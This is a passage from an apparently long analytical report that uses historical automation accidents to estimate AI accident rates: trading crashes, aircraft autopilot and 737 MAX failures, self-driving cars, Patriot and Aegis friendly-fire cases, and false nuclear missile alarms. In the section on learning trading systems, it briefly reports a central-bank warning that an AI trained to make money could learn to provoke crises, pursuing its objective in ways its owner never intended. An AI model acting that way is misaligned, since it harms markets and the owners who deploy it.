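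Low-priced shares meet the definition more easily, because US share prices normally move in steps of at least one cent. Ten one-cent steps amount to 0.8% of a $12.50 share and a larger percentage of a cheaper one, so for cheaper shares almost any run of ten steps within the time limit counts. A $100 share has to move by more than 80 cents. This may partly explain why the ten shares with the most events all belonged to financial institutions, since many bank shares became very cheap during the crisis of 2008. Johnson and colleagues suggest a deeper link between the small fractures and the crisis itself, but they would have to correct for share price to make this convincing.

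The small events are also of little use for estimating large ones. For events longer than a second, the sizes fit a power law, in which frequency falls by a fixed factor each time size doubles. The fit broke down when the researchers included shorter events. The chapter on severity examines the method of fitting a line to small events and extending it to large ones. Using the thousands of sub-second jumps to estimate market-wide crashes this way would mean extending a pattern that the jumps don't follow.

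### What limited the damage

In the 2010 flash crash, the most effective limit was a five-second pause in trading. It worked because nothing had happened to the companies in the index to justify such low prices, and people needed only a moment to notice. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, an advisory committee to the regulators thought the pause had worked well that day but could be too short if major news broke at the same time. That May, the SEC's chair told Congress that exchanges had also proposed a five-minute halt for any S&P 500 share that moved by more than 10% within five minutes.

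This kind of halt is triggered when a price moves 10% within five minutes. Knight's trades contributed to moves of more than 10% in 37 stocks, but over 45 minutes, and a price can move that far without moving 10% in any five-minute period. Such halts are good at catching sudden failures but may miss a fault that does the same damage slowly.

After the market closed on 6 May, the exchanges and the industry's own regulator agreed to cancel every trade priced at least 60% above or below the security's 2:40 price. This undid the most extreme trades, but the cutoff was arbitrary, and an investor who had sold at 59% below the 2:40 price got nothing back. Knight could not undo its losses this way and had to trade out of its positions.

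Human judgment was the last safeguard, and it ended the crash. Some investors knew roughly what a share was worth and were willing to buy when the price fell absurdly low, and the firms that had withdrawn came back once their staff had checked the data. This worked because a share in a profitable company was worth the same at 3:00 as at 2:30, and a trader with a few minutes to think could see this. Human judgment was also slow and sometimes made things worse, as it did at Knight.

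Financial loss is also an unusual kind of harm. Part of what Knight lost went to traders who got better prices, so the firm lost more than society did. A firm that runs out of capital can no longer trade, which roughly limits how much it can lose through its own fault. Exchanges can also cancel trades overnight, whereas deaths are irreversible. The severity of trading accidents is therefore a guide to the severity of AI accidents only where someone can halt every participant at once and reverse what happened in the meantime. Their frequency may be relevant more widely, because firms that deploy AI agents can also make ordinary engineering mistakes, such as leaving old code on a server or failing to connect a limit.

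### Trading systems that learn

The fund's algorithm in 2010 and Knight's router both followed rules written by programmers. Central banks have begun to worry about trading systems that learn their behaviour. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms relying on similar AI models or data could take similar positions and react the same way in a crisis, making it worse. The committee also said that a system trained to make money could learn that crises are profitable and act to make them more likely.

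These two warnings need different evidence. The first extends the older record. It concerns the crowding that Johnson and colleagues modelled, but traders would share strategies for a new reason, because many firms could rent the same few models. If crowding does drive sudden crashes, a crash rate measured when firms wrote their own, different algorithms would be too low for a market in which they all consult the same model. The second warning describes a system pursuing its objective in a way its owner never intended, and nothing in the accidents of 2010 or 2012 resembles it.

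## Accidents involving autopilots in aircraft and cars

Because airlines log every flight, the aviation record includes a reliable count of exposure, which the robot and trading records lack. Investigators also examine almost every fatal crash of a large jet and publish their findings. The record for cars is less complete. Nobody knows how many miles people drive with driver assistance switched on, but companies that run driverless cars do count their miles.

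### Fatal accidents per million flights

Commercial jets made about 35 million flights in 2025 and had three fatal accidents, or 0.09 per million flights, according to Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958* (2026). IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, reports one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights in 2021–2025, or 0.18 per million. The two rates cover different years and different aircraft. IATA includes turboprops, which had four of the eight fatal accidents it counted in 2025. The Airbus rate excludes the deadliest crash of 2025 because investigators have not yet classified its cause. In that crash, a Boeing 787 came down shortly after take-off and killed 260 people. Including it would raise the Airbus rate for 2025 to 0.11.

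Airbus sorts jets into four generations by the technology in the cockpit and calculates a ten-year average for each.

| Generation | New technology | Fatal accidents per million flights | Ten years ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (from 1952) | Dials and gauges, early autopilots | 2.45 | 1981 |
| 2 (from 1964) | More elaborate autopilots and automatic throttles | 1.11 | 2008 |
| 3 (from 1980) | Electronic displays, flight management computers, terrain warnings | 0.14 | 2025 |
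| 4 (from 1988) | Fly-by-wire with flight envelope protection | 0.04 | 2025 |

In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's controls send signals to computers, which move the surfaces on the wings and tail. Flight envelope protection is software in those computers that overrides commands that would take the aircraft outside its safe range, for example by raising the nose too far.

### How much of the fall is due to automation

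The rate in the last row is about one-sixtieth of the rate in the first, but the rows cover different decades. Engines, weather radar, pilot training and air traffic control all improved between 1981 and 2025, and Airbus attributes part of the decline to regulation, training and safety culture. Only generations 3 and 4 cover the same period, and the rate falls by a factor of three or four from generation 3 to generation 4.

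Even this comparison is between dissimilar aircraft, since generation 3 includes elderly MD-80s and 737s of 1980s design as well as modern jets. Airbus also has an interest in the result, since its aircraft make 79% of generation 4 flights. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) gives rates for each type, which allows a closer match. The older A320 family, in generation 4, has had about 0.07 fatal hull losses per million departures, compared with about 0.08 for its direct competitor from generation 3, the 737-600 to -900. (A hull loss is an aircraft destroyed or not worth repairing.) The A320 entered service almost ten years earlier, when flying was more dangerous, so its true advantage is probably larger than the difference between these rates. But much of the gap between the generations seems to come from how old the aircraft are and which airlines fly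 them.

Differences between regions support the same conclusion. Western and Central Africa had 11.6 hull losses per million departures in 2016–2025, compared with 0.19 in North and Central America. Old aircraft can't explain this gap, because even the first generation of jets had only 4.5 hull losses per million flights at the end of its record. The African rate is based on just six hull losses in about half a million departures, so the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 25, but even 4 is more than twenty times the rate in North and Central America. Runways, maintenance and training must matter a great deal. Western and Central Africa had no fatal accidents in those ten years, so a ranking based only on fatal accidents would have made it the safest region in the world.

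The best evidence for automation comes from two kinds of accident. Fatal collisions with terrain, in which the crew flies a working aircraft into the ground, were 87% less frequent in generation 3 aircraft than in generation 2. Fatal loss of control in flight was 91% less frequent in generation 4 than in generation 3. Terrain warnings and flight envelope protection, respectively, were designed to prevent these accidents, so they very probably contributed to the declines. However, only envelope protection acts by itself, while terrain warnings rely on the pilots to respond.

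### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed on an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, and its computers received contradictory speeds. The autopilot needs a reliable speed, so it disconnected. For the same reason, the flight computers switched to a backup mode in which flight envelope protection no longer prevented a stall, where the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose much of their lift. The pilots therefore had to fly by hand just as they lost this protection against their own mistakes.

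The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed from 35,000 to about 38,000 feet, slowed and stalled. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The speed readings returned to normal within about a minute. If the crew had held the pitch and engine power steady, the aircraft would probably have kept flying. Instead it fell at more than 10,000 feet per minute with its nose still raised.

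The warning then became misleading. Below 60 knots, the computers treated the sensor readings as invalid and silenced the stall warning. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the readings became valid and the warning came back, only to stop when he pulled up again. The captain returned from a rest break about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, but the crew never worked out that they were in a stall. The aircraft hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection, killing all 228 people on board.

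France's accident investigation bureau found that the pilots had no training in flying the aircraft by hand at high altitude, or in handling unreliable speed readings there. It also studied earlier flights on which similar aircraft had lost their speed readings while cruising, and those crews had kept control. Blocked speed sensors were fairly common and the crash was rare, so the base rate of such crashes depended mostly on how well crews took over from the autopilot. Airbus now reports no fatal loss of control in generation 4 aircraft for ten years, a period that begins well after this accident.

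### The 737 MAX

In the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, the automation kept counteracting the pilots' inputs, whereas on Air France 447 it had stopped working and left the pilots in charge. Boeing had fitted this version of the 737 with larger engines, mounted further forward on the wing, which tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. To compensate, engineers added software called MCAS that could push the nose down.

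MCAS operated when the autopilot was off and the flaps were up. On each flight it read only one of the two sensors that measure the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. If the reading was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal part of the tail for up to about nine seconds to lower the nose. The pilots could reverse the movement with a switch on the control column. But if the reading was still too high five seconds after they released it, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and it could repeat this indefinitely.

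On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Jakarta with a sensor reading about 21 degrees too high. The crew countered MCAS more than 20 times before they lost control. The crash killed 189 people, according to Flight Safety Foundation figures. A different crew had faced the same fault in the same aircraft the evening before. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit helped them decide to cut power to the tail's electric motor, and they landed safely. Their written report left out the most important symptoms, and the airline flew the aircraft again the next morning.

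Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted nose-down command and stop it within seconds, but the company had not described MCAS in the pilots' manual. After the crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the fault. It told airlines to remind pilots of the emergency procedure and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019 another faulty sensor triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX, and the aircraft crashed, killing 157 people. Regulators around the world grounded the fleet within days. The repaired software compares both sensors and pushes the nose down only once per event.

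An average accident rate is a poor guide to the risk of a design that has changed, as the 737 MAX shows. By Boeing's figures, the MAX has had 0.27 fatal hull losses per million departures, about three times the rate of the previous 737. But both crashes happened in the type's first 22 months, when fewer than 400 were in service and they had made perhaps half a million flights in total. That is about four fatal crashes per million flights, a worse rate than the first generation of jets had in 1981. There have been none in roughly seven million flights since then. As an estimate of the MAX's risk, 0.27 would have been far too low in early 2019 and is probably too high now.

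These crashes also violate the assumption that accidents are independent. Every MAX carried the same software, so a bad sensor on any of them could start the same sequence, and the first crash was evidence of a risk to the whole fleet. Many copies of one AI model would share faults in the same way. Still, each crash could kill only a limited number of people, mainly those on board, and regulators could ground every aircraft, though they did so only after the second crash.

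### Why the handover is hard

In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied operators of industrial plants, had already described the problem behind Air France 447. Her paper *Ironies of Automation* describes designers who regard people as unreliable and automate as much of the job as they can. The operator is left with whatever the designers could not work out how to automate, which tends to be the hardest part. The operator also has to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

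Bainbridge argued that people are badly suited to monitoring automation and taking over when it fails. They cannot pay attention to a screen for long when almost nothing happens on it, and their manual skills fade without practice. An operator who has not been controlling the process must also work out what state it is in before doing anything useful, and an emergency leaves little time for that. Operators usually take over when something unusual has gone wrong, so they need more skill than someone who does the job every day. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automation may require the most spending on training, because its operators get the least practice.

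Better automation fails less often, but each failure may become more dangerous because crews get less practice at taking over. In an invented example, a system hands over to the crew once in 1,000 flights and crews mishandle one handover in 10,000, which causes one accident in 10 million flights. An upgrade that cut handovers to one in 10,000 flights would reduce accidents tenfold if crews stayed as good as before. If lack of practice made crews five times as likely to mishandle a handover, the upgrade would only halve the accident rate. An engineer therefore cannot predict the accident rate from the reliability of the machine alone.

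Linda Onnasch and colleagues tested the argument in 2014 by combining the results of 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. They divided a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system counted as more automated if it did more of the work within a stage or took over a later one. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment and calculated Kendall's tau, which measures agreement between two rankings on a scale from +1 (identical) to −1 (exactly reversed).

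| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload reported by participants | 12 | −0.24 |

The first three results were statistically significant at the 5% level, and the fourth fell just short. People did better with more automation until it failed, and then they did worse. Tau measures how consistent this pattern was rather than how much worse they did, so nobody can convert −0.34 into a number of extra accidents.

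The trade-off looked much stronger in the six experiments that compared a system for analysing information with one that also chose the action. In these, the average tau was +0.68 for normal operation and −0.90 after a breakdown. This would explain why terrain warnings have been so successful, since they leave the choice of action to the pilots and keep them involved. But the −0.90 appears to come from only two experiments, because the other four did not measure performance after a breakdown.

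Most of the participants were students doing simplified tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict performance in complex workplaces, because they think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways that nobody can deduce from their parts. Their objection limits conclusions about the size of these effects. The direction is more certain, because the Air France investigation found the same weakness in professional pilots.

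### Driver assistance

A car with driver assistance steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. A driverless car needs no supervision within the area where it operates. Bainbridge's argument applies directly to driver assistance, and ordinary drivers have the added difficulty of no training in monitoring. The evidence on how badly they monitor is mixed. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, note that only some earlier studies found a marked increase in glances away from the road.

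The clearest case of failed monitoring occurred in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018, when a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. Uber planned to make the car driverless, but at this stage it paid a professional operator to sit behind the wheel and correct the car's mistakes, and the operator was streaming a television show on her phone.

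The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, found that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object and a bicycle, switching between these labels several times. With each change it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was moving steadily into the car's path. Its design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

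The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed the car to wait one second before reacting to an emergency, to prevent sudden braking for false alarms. The car began to slow and sounded an alert with 0.2 seconds left. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in automatic emergency braking, and a few months before the crash it had reduced the crew from two operators to one.

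The crash therefore involved a learned component that could not consistently classify what it detected, a delay that engineers had chosen, and an operator who was not watching. Investigators named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor. *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, a later reanalysis of the investigators' reports, groups the sources of risk into structural, organisational, technological, epistemic and cultural. Only one of these five categories is technological, so an estimator who classifies the crash as an "AI failure" would miss most of what went wrong.

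### Gaps in the crash reports

Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes in which driver assistance or a driverless system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. The first data, released in June 2022, listed 392 crashes with driver assistance over about ten months, 273 of them involving Teslas. This was not evidence that Teslas were more dangerous, because NHTSA had no count of the miles driven with the systems on, and a company can report only the crashes it knows about. Tesla's cars send crash data over a mobile connection, while some other manufacturers learn of a crash only when a customer complains.

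Tesla's own data are also incomplete. When NHTSA closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in 2024, it noted that the company mainly received data from crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device. Airbags deploy in only about 18% of crashes reported to the police. The investigation still found at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers had apparently misused the system in foreseeable ways.

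Companies can also omit important facts from their accident reports. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA did not mention the dragging, and the company later paid a $1.5 million penalty. Someone reading only those reports would have classed the event as an ordinary collision caused by the human driver.

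### Driverless cars and the denominator

Waymo runs a taxi service with nobody behind the wheel. Its cars rely heavily on trained neural networks to recognise other road users and predict their movements, so their controllers are at least partly learned. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study covering 56.7 million miles, Waymo researchers compared the cars' crash rate with a human benchmark based on police-reported crashes and state mileage figures. Crashes with a serious injury or worse were 85% less frequent for Waymo's cars (95% confidence interval 39% to 99%). Among the eleven crash types studied, the largest improvement was in collisions with other vehicles at intersections, where crashes causing any injury were 96% less frequent (87% to 99%).

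Newer figures cover more miles but have not been peer reviewed. EVWire, a trade newsletter citing Waymo's March 2026 update, reports that the company's cars had driven more than 220 million miles. Waymo claims they had 45 fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had, a 94% reduction. That implies about 48 such crashes for human drivers and about three for Waymo. If the human benchmark is exact, chance variation in a count of three puts the reduction between 82% and 99%. Four times the mileage has narrowed the interval considerably.

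The human benchmark is inexact and depends on the choice of reference class. In December 2025, Waymo estimated that human drivers had 0.10 serious-injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 0.39 in San Francisco. Its own rates were 0.01 and 0.02. Using Phoenix drivers as the benchmark for every city would make Waymo look much less impressive, though its rates in both cities would still be well below the benchmark. Waymo supplied the mileage data and most of the analysis, but outsiders can check many of its crashes against the reports to NHTSA.

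There are still too few miles to compare death rates. At the US average for 2023, 220 million miles would produce about two and a half fatal crashes, so even a record of none would be weak evidence of a lower rate. The chapter on catastrophes that have never happened covers how many safe miles it takes to prove very high reliability. There are enough miles, though, to estimate an injury crash rate for a partly learned controller. This was possible because injury crashes are fairly common, miles are easy to count, and each crash harms few people, so the company could keep driving while it collected the data.

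Waymo's software and the places it drives also keep changing. The company has added cities and airports, and by March 2026 its cars were driving more than 4 million miles a week. An accident rate from last year's software and streets may not apply to this year's, as happened in a more extreme way with the 737 MAX. In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 cars because some had driven past stopped school buses. Every car running that software had the fault, though it had no visible effect on the injury statistics.

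## Errors of automated air defence and missile warning systems

An air defence system can cause a fatal accident without malfunctioning, because it is designed to destroy whatever it identifies as an attacker. An unarmed missile warning system reports to commanders whether an attack is under way, and the danger is how they might respond to a wrong report.

### What the machines decide

The best-documented air defence errors involve Patriot, a US ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and several launchers. According to MIT Technology Review, the battery's computers distinguish between types of missile, predict where they will land and show the results as icons on a screen. The battery also sends coded signals to aircraft, and equipment on a friendly plane should reply with the right code. This exchange is called IFF, for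 "identification friend or foe".

In one mode the crew has to approve each shot, while in automatic mode the computer fires unless the crew stops it. The difference can be smaller than it sounds, because an operator with a minute to approve a shot knows little beyond what the computer shows.

Computers have less authority in missile warning than in air defence. In the US system of 1980, satellites and radars detected possible launches and computers turned the data into messages, but only people could order a response. The messages could still lead officers to ready bomber crews, because they had standing instructions to do so at any sign of an attack.

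### The Patriot cases of 2003

On 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. As the Tornado began its descent, the battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, so the battery appeared to be the target. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were broad enough to match an aircraft coming in to land. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, received no reply and fired, because they had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado when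 its path changed.

The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a loss of power that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The battery could have checked for a second, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, but it did not have that code loaded. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry listed all of these as contributing factors, along with the training, the rules for firing and the planning of flight routes. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), the American investigation concluded that the battery's crew had followed procedure and fired in "perceived self-defense".

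On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. This time the computer had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, who studies autonomous weapons, writes that the crew meant only to ready their launchers, but the battery was in automatic mode and fired.

There were probably many more misclassifications than shootings. In *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004), a television reporter who had spent part of the war with a Patriot battery describes operators seeing ballistic missiles that did not exist and friendly aircraft labelled as missiles. No public count includes these near misses.

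The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. It found that IFF had worked very poorly, as it had in earlier exercises, and that batteries received little information from other radars. It also found that Patriot's largely automatic operation was better suited to heavy missile attacks than to conditions in which many friendly aircraft were flying, and it recommended giving operators more control. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), operators had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had atrophied. Bainbridge had predicted this kind of decline twenty years earlier.

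More operator control has a drawback, because an air defence system can also fail by not firing. In February 1991 a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept an Iraqi missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 Americans. Government auditors, quoted by The Register (2004), traced the failure to a tiny timing error in the battery's software that grew the longer the computer ran. It had been running for about 100 hours. The failure killed nine times as many people as the two wrongful shootings of 2003. Slower, more careful crews would probably shoot down fewer friendly aircraft but miss more missiles, so counting only one kind of error can make a change look safer than it is.

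### Wrongful engagements per engagement

In 2003, Patriot batteries fired at nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and almost certainly hit at least eight. They also fired at two friendly aircraft, so 2 of their 11 engagements (18%) were wrongful. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory gives the same figure. Because there were only two wrongful engagements, the 95% confidence interval is wide, running from about 2% to 52%. One fewer would have lowered the rate to 10%, and one more would have raised it to 25%.

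The number of times Patriot attacked friendly targets is open to dispute. The television programme *60 Minutes* reported three such attacks in 12 uses. The Defense Science Board's friendly-fire incidents include one in which a US F-16 fired on a Patriot battery that its pilot had mistaken for an enemy missile site. This may be the third case in the programme's count.

The choice of denominator matters even more than the count.

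| Unit of exposure | Approximate amount | Wrongful engagements |
|---|---|---|
| Engagements | 11 | 2 in 11 |
| Days of operation, summed over batteries | 1,800 | 1 in 900 |
| Coalition flights | 41,000 | 1 in 20,500 |
| Possible observations of friendly aircraft | millions | at most about 2 per million |

The rate in the second row is based on the Defense Science Board's rounded figure of 60 batteries operating for 30 days. Using the U.S. Army's count of 54 batteries would change the rate to about 1 in 800.

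The rate per engagement is about 3,700 times the rate per flight, although both describe the same two accidents. The rate per engagement is misleading because it leaves out every occasion on which a battery detected a friendly aircraft and did not fire. There were more than 4,000 coalition flights for each Iraqi missile, so even a very low error rate per flight could produce a large share of wrongful shots. If Iraq had fired 90 missiles and nothing else had changed, the wrongful share would have been about 2%, but the danger to pilots would have been the same. Applying the 18% to another system therefore assumes the same ratio of friendly to enemy targets as in that month of the war.

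### The Vincennes and the 2007 gun accident

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats and carried Aegis, a system that combines radar tracking with control of the ship's missiles. The airliner had taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. About seven minutes later, the cruiser's captain fired two missiles at it after his crew told him it was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards the ship.

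The Navy's inquiry compared the crew's statements with the data Aegis had recorded. The aircraft had been climbing throughout and sending a civilian code. The inquiry concluded that the data were correct and that the crew, under great stress, had misread them.

The Vincennes case would not count as an automation error on this finding, but the design of the displays may have contributed. The ship's large screens did not show altitude, so operators had to read it from a small display and work out for themselves whether it was rising or falling. The inquiry recommended improving this. Some later analysts also point out that Aegis had changed the airliner's track number and given the old number to a distant aircraft that was descending, so an operator who looked up the old number would have seen a descent.

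The average number of deaths per incident depends heavily on whether the Vincennes is included. The two Patriot shootings killed three people, an average of 1.5 per shooting. Adding the Vincennes raises the average to about 98.

The third case is easier to classify. In October 2007, during a South African army exercise, a computer-controlled anti-aircraft gun swung round while firing and killed nine soldiers. Early press reports suggested a software fault, and discussions of autonomous weapons still cite the accident as a robot gun out of control. The official inquiry blamed a mechanical failure in which a small pin broke. A gun with no computer could have failed in the same way, so the accident counts as a machinery failure.

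A reasonable test for including a case is whether the automation gave a wrong result or acted without the approval its operators expected. Both Patriot cases meet this test, the South African gun case does not, and the Vincennes case depends on whether a confusing display counts as a wrong result. Other collections use different criteria. The AI Incident Database, which gathers reports of harm from AI, includes the Tornado case, although Patriot classified targets using criteria programmed by engineers. Anyone using such a database to count accidents with learned systems would need to remove cases like this.

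Similar problems recurred in December 2024, when the US cruiser Gettysburg, another Aegis ship, mistook an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea for a missile and shot it down. Both aviators ejected and survived. The Navy's investigation, released a year later, found that the captain's decision to fire was wrong given the information the ship had. It also found problems with training and with the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft. Like the Vincennes accident, this one had both human and technical causes.

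### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), gives the fullest public count of missile warning errors. It describes three levels of conference for dealing with a possible attack. Duty officers at four command posts first held a missile display conference to examine the data. If the commander of NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that ran the warning centre, thought a threat was possible, more senior officers joined a threat assessment conference. The president joined at the third level, the missile attack conference.

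| Level | 1979 | January–June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display conference, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display conference, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment conference | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack conference | 0 | 0 |

Officers held about seven conferences a day, two a week about a possible threat, and one threat assessment conference every four or five months. They held almost a thousand of the daily conferences for every threat assessment conference.

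Even the smallest count, that of threat assessment conferences, is uncertain. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), by Congress's auditor, the GAO, lists five, including one on 6 June 1980 that is not among the senators' four. But a White House memo written that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), says that officers contained the alarm before it reached this level, so the senators' count is probably right.

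Two of the four conferences followed detections of real objects. On 15 March 1980 the Soviet Union launched four missiles from submarines in a training exercise, and one at first seemed to be heading for the United States. On 3 October 1979 a radar misidentified part of an old rocket falling from orbit as a missile. *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979) states that the radar reported with high confidence that the missile would land off the coast of Oregon. William Odom, a White House military assistant, was on the call. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) reports that he found it "chilling" and wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes.

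The other two conferences resulted from errors inside the warning system. On 9 November 1979, data from a simulated Soviet attack got into NORAD's live computers, and screens showed 1,400 missiles on their way, according to the National Security Archive. The Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that NORAD launched ten fighters and that the president's airborne command post took off without him. Officers checked with the radar sites, which saw no attack. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* reports that relations with Moscow were calm enough for people to doubt the warning from the start. NORAD later built a separate test centre for $16 million so that nobody would have to run tests on the live system.

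The alarm of 3 June 1980 began at 2:26 a.m. A screen at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the US bombers, showed two missiles launched from submarines and soon afterwards showed 200. Bomber crews went to their aircraft and started the engines. Other command posts then received different missile counts at different times. An airborne command post in the Pacific took off. More than half an hour passed before officers ended their conference about the alarm.

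A faulty chip that cost 46 cents caused the false warnings. NORAD constantly sent test messages to the other command posts to check the lines. These messages used the same format as a real warning, but with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip replaced some of the zeros with twos at random. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route and showed nothing unusual, and NORAD had no display of the messages it was sending.

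Officers at all the command posts soon concluded that the alarm was false. The satellites and radars had detected no launches, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and the displays at the command posts showed different attacks. NORAD installed a software check to catch the error if it recurred, but the check failed on 6 June, and bomber crews started their engines again. Afterwards NORAD changed the test messages so that they no longer resembled a warning.

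### Independent checks and the Soviet alarm of 1983

Officers caught each computer error by comparing the computer's message with the sensor data. Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon could do this in June 1980 because some of the sensor data reached them without passing through NORAD's computers. The comparison would not have helped if the sensors had been wrong.

To warn of missile attack, the United States relied on satellites, which detect the heat of a rocket motor, and radars, which track the missile itself. As a hypothetical example, if each type of sensor falsely showed an attack in one half-hour out of 10,000, and their errors were independent, both would do so in the same half-hour about once in 5,700 years. But if one faulty computer can corrupt both signals, this calculation no longer applies, because the rate of false double warnings depends on how often that computer fails.

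On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported the launch of one American missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the satellite centre, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and he did not fully trust the new system. The missiles would not have come within range of Soviet ground radars for several minutes, so he had to decide before radar could check the satellite report. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket motors.

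Petrov was right, but his judgment was less certain than that of the American officers in June 1980, who could compare the computer's warning with the direct data. The data contradicted the computer, and several groups of people could see this. Petrov had to rely on what he expected an attack to look like, and a small real attack would have looked the same as the false alarm.

### Secrecy as a source of undercounting

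Many of these errors became public only years later. Petrov's story emerged in the 1990s. The alarms of 3 and 6 June 1980 made the news at the time, but the public did not learn until 2012 that the same chip had caused an earlier one on 28 May, when screens showed thousands of missiles for about six seconds. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter about all three alarms in a memo, the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), which says the fixes should go ahead with "a minimum of publicity".

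Hart and Goldwater found that before June 1980 nobody had kept a list of false messages caused by computer or communications faults. NORAD officials guessed that there were two or three a year, but the faulty chip alone produced three in ten days.

The period for which figures are public may not be typical either. Odom (1978) reported in *Daily Report Item*, a memo released in 2013, that a computer mistake had led to a threat assessment conference on 21 June 1978, the third that year. That is about six a year, more than twice the rate in Hart and Goldwater's figures. The first two may have followed real Soviet launches, so this doesn't show that computers failed twice as often, but it does show how much an estimate can depend on which eighteen months a Senate report covered.

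Secrecy can hide the most serious military errors, because these are the ones that embarrass governments or reveal weaknesses to an enemy, whereas the road accidents most likely to go unrecorded are minor. After the alarm of November 1979, the *New York Times* reported that it had not been urgent enough for anyone to notify top officials. According to the memoirs of Robert Gates, a later defence secretary, Odom had woken the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, who was a minute away from calling the president when he learned that it was a false alarm. Gates's account may merge two events, since the hour and the rising number of missiles resemble the alarm of June 1980. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* reports that NORAD took three minutes to recognise and correct the November error, while the National Security Archive's summary indicates at least eight.

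The air defence record has similar gaps, and the Defense Science Board's full report on Patriot is still classified. Even less is public about other nuclear powers' systems. An estimator should treat the American counts as a minimum for one country, and not take the lack of published alarms elsewhere as evidence of safer systems.

### How an error could have led to a global catastrophe

The harm that a single error could cause was limited in the robot, trading and aviation records. It is also limited in air defence, since each missile usually destroys one target. Governments built missile warning systems, however, to inform decisions about using thousands of nuclear weapons. A nuclear war could kill far more than 1% of humanity, and if leaders had believed a false alarm, no physical barrier would have prevented them from starting one.

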